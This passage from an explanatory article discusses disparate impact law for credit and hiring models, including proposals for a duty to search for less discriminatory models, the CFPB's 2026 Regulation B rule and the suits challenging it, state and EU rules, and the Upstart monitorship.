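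Courts and agencies disagree about how well the alternative has to perform. In 1989 the Supreme Court required the alternative to be equally effective and counted its cost against it. Two years later, Congress restored the law on this point to what it had been the day before that decision. That earlier law was unclear, so some courts still require an "equally effective" alternative and others a "comparably effective" one.

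*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) favours the looser reading and cites a 2021 bulletin from the Federal Housing Finance Agency. In the bulletin's example, a lender would break the law by keeping an input to an underwriting model that sharply lowers approvals for Black borrowers but only marginally improves the model's predictions. On this reading, a lender might have to choose M2 over M1 in the earlier list of five models, because M2 has half the gap and is only 0.2 points less accurate.

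### The argument for a duty to search

Black and colleagues, who are computer scientists and legal scholars, want the law to require companies to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before they deploy a model in employment, housing or credit. They base their argument on four premises.

**A less discriminatory model almost always exists.** This premise rests on model multiplicity, which means that many equally accurate models are possible. A developer is therefore very unlikely to have picked the one with the smallest disparity.

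This is convincing, but it doesn't show that the difference would be large. Black and colleagues count a model as less discriminatory only if it reduces the disparity meaningfully. They accept that a baseline with few errors and a large disparity may leave little room for that, and that developers can't easily find every model that exists in theory.

**Developers won't find a less discriminatory model by accident.** Each decision in building a model, such as which features to include, leaves other options untested, and a developer who measures only accuracy has no reason to go back and try them.

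Developers can search for a less discriminatory model more easily than anyone else. They already train and compare candidates, so they only need to add another measurement. A rejected applicant may not know that a disparity exists, and would need the model, the training data and a record of the developer's choices to look for an alternative. Paul Ohm, who reviewed the article for the online law journal Jotwell, calls this search "daunting" even for a plaintiff who gets the data, because it would still take a lot of time and money.

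**The legal premise for requiring a search is that a model isn't necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally good but less discriminatory one.** Accepting this premise would move part of the question from step three to step two. The company would have to show that it had searched, and the applicant could still offer an alternative afterwards.

There is some precedent for requiring such a search. In 1993 a federal appeals court considered a pizza company's ban on beards, which disproportionately excluded Black men because they more often have a skin condition that makes shaving difficult. The court found no business necessity for the ban, since the company could have made a medical exception. Under federal guidelines from 1978, employers validating a selection test should also make "a reasonable effort to become aware of" alternatives.

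Other authorities suggest that companies have no duty to search. Congress put the burden of proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists on the plaintiff in employment cases in 1991, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development did the same for housing in 2013. When Black and colleagues published their proposal, no court had decided whether a company must search for alternative algorithms.

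The proposed duty would require a company to have ways to collect or infer people's demographic groups, test for disparities before and after deployment, search for alternatives, and decide when to adopt one. The company would also have to record why it stopped searching. Whether the search was reasonable would depend on its cost, good industry practice, and how severe the disparity was.

### Objections and replies

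Critics say the duty would force companies to prove that no less discriminatory model exists, even though nobody can train every possible model. Black and colleagues reply that a company would have to show only that it made a reasonable effort to find one. That standard still leaves companies unsure how much searching is enough. A stopping rule like the one Hays and colleagues propose could help a company show that it ended its search in good faith.

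Matthew Scherer, Allan King and Marko Mrkonich proposed a narrower rule in 2019. If a plaintiff finds a better model that the employer didn't know about, a court could order the employer to change its model but not to pay for past decisions. The employer would be liable for past decisions only if it had considered and rejected the alternative. This seems fair to an employer that searched and missed the better model, but it gives other employers a reason not to search, because a company that never measures disparities can't knowingly reject a fairer model. If the law required a search, the failure to measure disparities would count against the company.

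Doubts about how much disparity a search can remove are harder to answer in general. Black and colleagues argue that many models covered by discrimination law are inaccurate enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. But when models were retrained on German Credit, no reduction in disparity held up on new data, which shows that even a diligent search can fail. A duty to search is therefore easier to defend than a duty to find a less discriminatory model, although some civil rights advocates may think it too weak because it doesn't require a result.

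Another objection is that the search itself could be unlawful because it uses race or sex. Black and colleagues reply that a company can compare models without using group data in training, and that testing alone shouldn't count as disparate treatment. They prefer this to building fairness into training, partly because scholars disagree about when the law allows that.

Their reply is more convincing for measuring a disparity than for acting on it. A lender that picks Model 2 because it approves more of group B has used group data to choose a model, even if the model itself doesn't use applicants' group membership. One defence is that Model 2 applies the same rule to every applicant. Some opponents of disparate impact law would still object, because they think the threat of liability pushes companies towards racial balancing, which they consider unconstitutional.

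### What counts as an alternative?

A plaintiff who searches for a less discriminatory model after deployment has data on real applicants that the company lacked. Laufer and colleagues show that a rule can be perfectly accurate on one dataset and have no gap between groups on another just by memorising the people in both.

Laufer and colleagues point out that there is no clear line between an ordinary model and a rule that just lists names, which no court would accept. A nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcome of the most similar past case, gets a perfect score on its own training data, and so does a large enough neural network. A legal definition that requires only equal accuracy and a smaller gap between groups on existing records would therefore allow models that are useless for new applicants.

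Developers normally solve this problem by testing the model on data they have held back. Laufer and colleagues argue that no such data exist in a lawsuit, because both sides have seen the records. They propose that a court ask how well the alternative can reasonably be projected to perform on future applicants. This means judging the model itself as well as its measured performance. If the lender uses a scorecard with 12 features, a scorecard with 11 of them is a credible alternative. A tree with thousands of branches that does slightly better on the same records is much less credible, since simpler models tend to generalise better.

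This is a sensible test, but judges would have to answer a technical question that has no numerical answer, and each side will have an expert. A court could make the question easier by withholding some recent applications from both sides until they have chosen their models, and then testing the models on them. That would work for selection rates but less well for accuracy, because nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

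The right standard may also depend on how the alternative model is used. Laufer and colleagues distinguish between using it as evidence that past discrimination was avoidable, using it to replace the current model, and using the threat of it to make companies search for one. A model that the company couldn't have identified at the time is weak evidence of past wrongdoing, but it may still be a good replacement.

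### How federal agencies withdrew

Until 2025, federal policy was moving towards a duty to search. Officials at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lending, called rigorous searches for alternatives a critical part of complying with fair lending law. In a 2024 report, the agency said it had directed lenders to set up a process for considering a range of less discriminatory models.

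An executive order of April 2025 reversed that policy by telling agencies to abandon disparate impact liability as far as possible. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed changing Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, but the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed. The final rule appeared on April 22, 2026 and took effect on July 21 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). By then the agency had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

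The old regulation recognised an "effects test" for lending, but the new one states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for one. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB justifies this change mainly by the act's wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act because that law makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase about results. The credit act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, which the CFPB reads as covering only intentional discrimination.

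Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. They also note that the act makes punitive damages depend partly on whether a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations aren't. The CFPB answers that the text matters more than the report, and that the damages clause could refer to different degrees of intent.

The 2015 decision also complicates the CFPB's position, because the Court allowed disparate impact claims under a second section of the housing law, on real estate transactions. Like the credit act, that section has no wording about effects. The CFPB argues that the section is different because it contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. It finds no comparable exemption in the credit act.

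Courts will ultimately decide whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the act allows such claims, though with little analysis of its text, and two more have assumed so without deciding.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The plaintiffs are also challenging two other parts of the rule, which narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It is the second suit against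 the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims under federal antidiscrimination law, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, August 7, 2026).

### What remains in force

Agencies can stop enforcing a statute, but they can't repeal it. Private suits under federal law stand roughly as follows in December 2026.

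| Area | Statute | Can someone sue over disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Yes. Congress wrote these claims into the statute in 1991 |
| Housing, including mortgages | Fair Housing Act | Yes. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2015 |
| Other credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed. The CFPB's rule rejects such claims, and courts may disagree |

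The change therefore matters most for credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some business lending, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. Even if courts reject the CFPB's reading, lenders may have a defence for decisions made in the meantime, because the credit act protects companies that followed an official CFPB rule in good faith before a court struck it down.

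State law still applies. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules.

- **New Jersey** adopted detailed regulations on disparate impact in December 2025, under its Law Against Discrimination. They cover lending as well as employment and housing.
- **Massachusetts** has used its own law against a lender's model. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and that one input, the average default rate at an applicant's college, put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.
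- **Colorado** passed a broader law on artificial intelligence in 2024. It would have required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as lending and hiring. Legislators then postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they debated changes, so a company there should check the current text before relying on the 2024 version.

None of this explicitly requires lenders to train and compare alternative models, but a lender that operates nationally can't safely ignore disparate impact. Several industry groups made this point to the CFPB, and some asked it to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race to test their own decisions.

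European Union law puts more emphasis on testing in advance. The AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Their providers must examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable steps to prevent and reduce them. They may use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this when strictly necessary and with safeguards, which addresses a problem US lenders still face. These duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

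The AI Act doesn't require providers to choose the fairest of several accurate models, but EU equality law comes closer to doing so. It prohibits a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. As in the US argument about step two, a claimant could argue that a model isn't necessary if an equally good one would have done less harm.

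### What lenders have found in practice

Lenders rarely publish their searches, but Black and colleagues cite one report from FairPlay, a vendor that works with lenders. FairPlay found no suitable alternative in 100 searches, while 300 searches produced some that were both accurate and fairer. Black and colleagues take this as a sign that the main constraint is how much a company is willing to spend, though the result could also partly reflect luck.

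The search with the most public detail concerns Upstart's lending model, which used information about borrowers' education. Civil rights groups worried that this discriminated by race. In December 2020 the company agreed to an independent monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax. Koepke and Hsu advised one of the civil rights groups during the process, but the article draws only on the monitor's public reports.

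The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants significantly less often than non-Hispanic white applicants. The monitor then looked for alternative models by trying every combination of the model's input features and by tuning hyperparameters. It would not recommend a model that created a new disparity for another protected group.

The monitor used the uncertainty in the original model's score to decide whether an alternative was accurate enough. Upstart scored its model on five portions of its data and averaged the results. From the variation among them, the monitor calculated that the average was uncertain by about 10 points in either direction on Upstart's own error measure at 68% confidence, and by 20 points at 95%. The monitor reasoned that an alternative scoring within the range probably met the same business need, because Upstart had already accepted a model whose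 performance was that uncertain.

One of the alternatives significantly reduced the disparities for Black and Hispanic applicants and stayed within the 10-point range. Another reduced them more but stayed only within the 20-point range. Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would reduce accuracy unacceptably.

Upstart's objection to the method was reasonable, whatever the merits of the particular models. Suppose the original model's errors on the five portions are 1,000, 1,010, 980, 1,012 and 1,018, an average of 1,004. If an alternative's error is exactly 5 points higher on every portion, its average of 1,009 is well within the 10-point range, even though it is consistently worse. The range measures how much one model's score varies between portions of data, not how precisely two models can be compared on the same data. It also gets wider when a lender has less data,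 so under this test small lenders would have to accept bigger losses of accuracy than large ones.

But a consistent loss can still be too small to matter to the business. Upstart and the monitor needed to agree on how much money a point of error was worth, which they couldn't determine from a statistical range.

The search took almost two years, and Upstart had replaced its model before the monitor presented alternatives to it. Black and colleagues see this as a reason to search during development, when a better model can still be used. In their final report in 2024, the parties still disagreed about accuracy but agreed that regulators should explain how lenders ought to find, assess and adopt less discriminatory models.
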